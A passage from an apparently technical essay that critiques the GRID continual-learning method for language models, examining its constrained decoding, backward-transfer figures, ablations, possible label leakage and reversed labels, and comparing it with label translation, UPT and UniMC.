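P = softmax(M ⊙ z), where M_j = 1 if v_j is in the label set and 0 otherwise

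Taken literally, this formula doesn't exclude any tokens. It multiplies the scores of forbidden tokens by 0, but a token with a score of 0 still has a weight of e⁰ = 1. If the two permitted tokens had scores of −2 and −3, their weights would be 0.14 and 0.05, so every forbidden token would outweigh both. The usual method sets forbidden scores to minus infinity, and GRID's code presumably does the same.

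When a label has several tokens, the allowed tokens should depend on what has already been generated. For example, if the labels "choice1" and "choice2" each split into "choice" and a digit, the program should allow only "choice" at the start, then "1" or "2", and then the end of the answer. Using one fixed list of tokens for every step would also allow answers such as "choicechoice".

For the competition item, the model now only has to choose between "1" and "2". If it picks "1", the program converts "choice1" back to 0 and marks the answer correct. The restriction stops the model from answering with BoolQ's "true" or "false", but it doesn't help the model infer why the man lost. A model that has forgotten COPA will still return one of the two permitted labels.

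### What the scores measure

Tiwari and colleagues tested GRID on the usual fifteen tasks in six orders. They used T5 and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) with 60 million to 770 million parameters, and ran some tests on larger models. All the models had the same amount of training, which they call a fair comparison with earlier work. They lacked the resources for the original, much longer training of Progressive Prompts. But the label words differed, at least for COPA, so the comparison is fair only in its training settings.

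The main measure of forgetting is *backward transfer*:

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), for i from 1 to T − 1

R_i,i is the accuracy on task i just after the model learns it, and R_T,i is the accuracy on the same task after all T tasks. A BWT of −35 points means that accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 35 points. These are the averages for T5-large, with a final column calculated from the other two:

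| Method | Reported accuracy | BWT, in points | Implied final accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Prompts | 76.0% | −66.8 | 14% |
| SHLPT | 77.8% | −55.4 | 26% |
| GRID | 79.2% | −34.9 | 47% |

The reported accuracy was probably measured just after each method learned each task, or when the model was told the task. It can't be the accuracy at the end of training when the model isn't told the task. If Progressive Prompts had finished at 76.0% after losing 66.8 points on each earlier task, its average accuracy before the loss would have been about 140%. The last column therefore treats the reported accuracy as the accuracy before forgetting and subtracts 14/15 of the loss, because the model has had no time to forget the last of the 15 tasks.

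The same accuracy table lists ordinary fine-tuning at 8.3%, which makes sense only if it was measured after the model had forgotten earlier tasks, so the table seems to mix two kinds of measurement. By accuracy alone, GRID leads Progressive Prompts by only 3.2 points, and on Flan-T5-large it is slightly behind (77.5% against 78.2%). On the four-task sequence, SHLPT scores 80.1%, well ahead of GRID's 74.6%.

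If the implied figures are about right, GRID finishes only 12 points above the roughly 35% that guessing among each task's permitted answers would give, and Progressive Prompts finishes 21 points below it. A model that had forgotten every task could therefore beat Progressive Prompts just by guessing among the permitted answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also count forgotten tasks. They retest all the earlier tasks after each new one, for a total of 105 checks over the full sequence, and count a task as forgotten if its accuracy is below 20%. GRID averaged 13.8 forgotten tasks, SHLPT 64.0 and Progressive Prompts 78.7. The threshold favours any method that restricts the possible answers. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will score about 50%, so the count will miss that task even if the model has completely forgotten it.

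GRID's few-shot performance is also unclear. In the separate test of training size, it scored zero on Amazon with both 20 and 200 examples per class. Constrained decoding would make a zero very unlikely, so those runs probably didn't use it, and they don't show how well the complete system works with few examples.

### Which part of GRID reduces forgetting?

Tiwari and colleagues removed GRID's parts one after another and measured BWT on three task orders. A later version of the paper adds Qwen-3-4B, a newer model of a different design. Each row below removes one more part:

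| Version of GRID | BWT, T5-large | BWT, Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −35.1 | −44.2 |
| Without merging prompts | −34.9 | −43.9 |
| Also without constrained decoding | −68.6 | −79.6 |
| Also without choosing representative examples | −69.2 | −80.1 |
| Also without identifying tasks and renaming labels | −70.1 | −81.1 |

Removing constrained decoding increased forgetting by 34 points for T5-large and 36 for Qwen. Removing task identification and the new label names increased it by only about one point for each model. For T5-large, the final row of the ablation table is Progressive Prompts.

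This one-point difference doesn't show how much the new names help, because by that stage the models could write anything. Names might matter more, or less, when the model has to choose among them. The missing test would apply constrained decoding to Progressive Prompts with its original hand-written labels. If forgetting then fell to about 35 points, the automatic names would have contributed almost nothing. This would need no further training, since only the decoding would change.

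Results on open-ended tasks also suggest that the restriction matters most. The later version of the paper tests GRID on tasks from SuperNI that have written instructions but no fixed list of answers. GRID's forgetting was 6.1 points lower than that of Progressive Prompts in one task order and 10.5 points lower in another, compared with an average of 31.9 points lower on the classification tasks. Its advantage over SHLPT was only 1.1 and 2.8 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but GRID's advantage was much smaller without a list of labels to choose from.

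*Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026), a continual learning paper that cites GRID, studies how a model can selectively improve what it learned earlier. The GRID paper lists this as future work.

### Does the label set give the task away?

By Tiwari and colleagues' own definition, a model doing task-agnostic inference gets only the input and the pool of prompts. But the formula for identifying the task also uses the candidate labels for that task. If an evaluator supplies this list with every test input, the system receives a strong hint. Even a list of bare numbers gives away a lot, because the tasks have different numbers of classes:

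| Labels on the list | Possible tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | QQP, RTE, SST-2, IMDB, WiC, COPA, BoolQ, MultiRC |
| 3 | MNLI, CB |
| 4 | AG News |
| 5 | Amazon, Yelp |
| 10 | Yahoo Answers |
| 14 | DBpedia |

A list of four, ten or fourteen labels identifies the task. MNLI and CB have the same number of labels, as do Amazon and Yelp, but confusing the tasks in either pair does little harm if both use the same words for the same classes. So counting the labels is enough to find the right set of answers for seven of the fifteen tasks. For the other eight, the system has to use the input, although descriptive labels such as "entailment" would narrow down the choice.

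A fair comparison would give the list to every method or to none. GRID could work without it by storing the renamed labels during training and using the input to choose which set applies. Peng and colleagues' system usually matched an input to the right task, so this is feasible. But GRID would then have no stored labels for a task it wasn't trained on.

The rules for recognising tasks are another source of outside knowledge, because somebody has to decide in advance which task types exist and which labels and input fields indicate them. This is still manual work, although one rule can cover several datasets.

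The helper model also adds knowledge that the baselines lack. Even the smallest Phi-3.5 model has 3.8 billion parameters, about five times as many as T5-large, and is trained to follow instructions. It may be able to answer many of the test questions on its own. Running the helper alone with the same label lists would show whether GRID improves on it.

### When the inferred labels are wrong

If GRID chooses the wrong task, constrained decoding prevents the model from recovering. For example, a model restricted to "positive" and "negative" can't answer a COPA item correctly. Suppose GRID finds the right label set for 90% of inputs and the model answers 80% of those correctly. Accuracy is then at most 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. All the answers would also look valid, so counting unrecognised outputs would no longer reveal the problem.

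Reversed labels are even harder to notice. If a model is right with probability a on a two-class task, and the program reverses the two labels for a share r of the items, its accuracy becomes

(1 − r) · a + r · (1 − a)

With a = 0.9, reversing one item in ten lowers accuracy to 82%, and reversing every item lowers it to 10%, although the model still separates the classes just as well as before.

The helper can't reliably infer what each label means, because the formula gives it an input and a list of labels but no correct answer. A film review doesn't indicate whether 1 means favourable. If the helper assumed that 1 is the affirmative answer, as in CoLA, it would reverse the labels in RTE, where 1 means "not_entailment". Several labelled training examples would settle the question. It therefore makes more sense to infer the label names once from labelled examples and store them than to infer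 them again for each test input.

Reversing the label words before training lowers accuracy less if they stay reversed at test time, because the model can learn the reversed meanings. With few examples, it may learn them only partly. In the LM-BFF experiment with 16 examples per class, swapping "great" and "terrible" still lowered accuracy by more than nine points. Tiwari and colleagues don't separately report how accurately the task is identified or how often the renamed labels point in the right direction, so it is unclear how often either error occurs.

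### Better names for yes and no

The evidence that new label names can help is better when the task is known. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, tested *label translation*, which replaces an uninformative label with a short description. A person can write the description, or an instruction-tuned model can write it when given the task's question and asked to explain the label in three words or less. For a question about whether a contract gives a right to audit, the people in the study translated "Yes" as "Right to audit" and "No" as "No right to audit".

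The system adds each description to the text in turn and records a language model's activations for both versions. It then trains a small network, or probe, to decide from the activations which version is right. This training uses no correct answers. One term in the training objective rewards confident choices, and another keeps the probe from giving the same answer every time. The system trains nine probes and uses the most confident one.

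Scoville and colleagues removed only the step that translates labels into descriptions and tested the effect on CUAD, a set of 38 yes/no tasks about legal contracts. F1 (out of 100) fell from 93.4 to 86.5 with Mistral-7B and from 80.1 to 75.7 with Llama-3-8B. GRID lacks this comparison, but people wrote the descriptions used here, so the result doesn't show that a model could write equally good ones.

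The study also tried automatic descriptions, using instruction-tuned versions of the two models instead of the base versions it used with human descriptions. On CUAD, Mistral scored 91.3 with automatic descriptions and 93.1 with human ones, while Llama scored 88.9 with automatic descriptions and 79.8 with human ones. The change of model could account for either difference. Scoville and colleagues call the automatic version a proof of concept.

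Scoville and colleagues also had to deal with reversed labels. The probe's training treats the two answers symmetrically, so a probe can separate the contracts perfectly and still get every answer wrong. The figures above come from tests that used the correct answers afterwards to decide which group got which label. To avoid needing those answers, the researchers first trained each probe briefly to connect the descriptions, or short prompts containing them, with the right class numbers.

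| Descriptions and model | CUAD, direction set with correct answers | CUAD, direction set by the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Mistral-7B | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Automatic, Mistral-7B Instruct | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Human, Llama-3-8B | 79.8 | 75.9 |
| Automatic, Llama-3-8B Instruct | 88.9 | 63.4 |

The extra training worked well for Mistral with human descriptions but lowered Llama's score by 25.5 points with automatic ones. Reversals can't explain all of the differences, since the same Llama model scored higher with the extra training on another legal dataset, 77.9 against 69.7. Still, the large drops show that a system can have useful information about the classes but give them the wrong names.

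Label translation has another limit, which applies to COPA. Scoville and colleagues say that a description should fit every example in the dataset, which rules out labels such as "A" and "B" when the options change with each question. In COPA, "Choice1" means sabotage in one item and running out of onions in another, so no helper model could find a more descriptive name that is correct for both.

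### Putting the options in the input

Another approach is to keep the existing label words and list them in the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Towards Unified Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Text Classification*. Their method, UPT, adds a short list of options to each input, such as "Is it great or terrible?" They also considered combining the label words from all tasks into one large set of possible outputs, but decided against it because more possible outputs make training harder and the set might not include the words a new task needs.

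UPT lists the answer options in the input instead of constraining decoding, so the model still assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The model can use the options to infer what the question is as well as which answers are expected. GRID's mask can't help with this because it only restricts T5 to "choice1" or "choice2" after T5 has processed the question. The two methods could be combined.

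To build UPT, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on full datasets from other kinds of task, then fine-tuned it on 16 examples per class of the target task. Before a sentiment test, for example, they trained the model on inference and paraphrase tasks. These datasets use only a small range of label words, so they also trained it on ordinary sentences with an adjective removed. The model had to choose the missing word from two options, such as "effective" and "ineffective". UPT consistently beat earlier prompt-based methods. Some of its advantage may come from the additional training data, so the researchers also tested a version trained only on the target task.

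UniMC, introduced the same year by Yang and colleagues, goes further towards removing task-specific label words. It places a blank beside each option, predicts "yes" or "no" for every blank, and picks the option with the highest probability of "yes". In every task, "yes" means that the option is correct. For the COPA item, the model would put "yes" beside the sabotage. It would not need to use "true" for both the second sentence in COPA and an affirmative answer in BoolQ.

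Both methods still need a list of options. A COPA item contains its own, so a program can find them without knowing the dataset's name. But a film review could come from IMDB, which has two classes, or from Amazon, which has five, and the text alone may not show which set of labels the evaluator expects.
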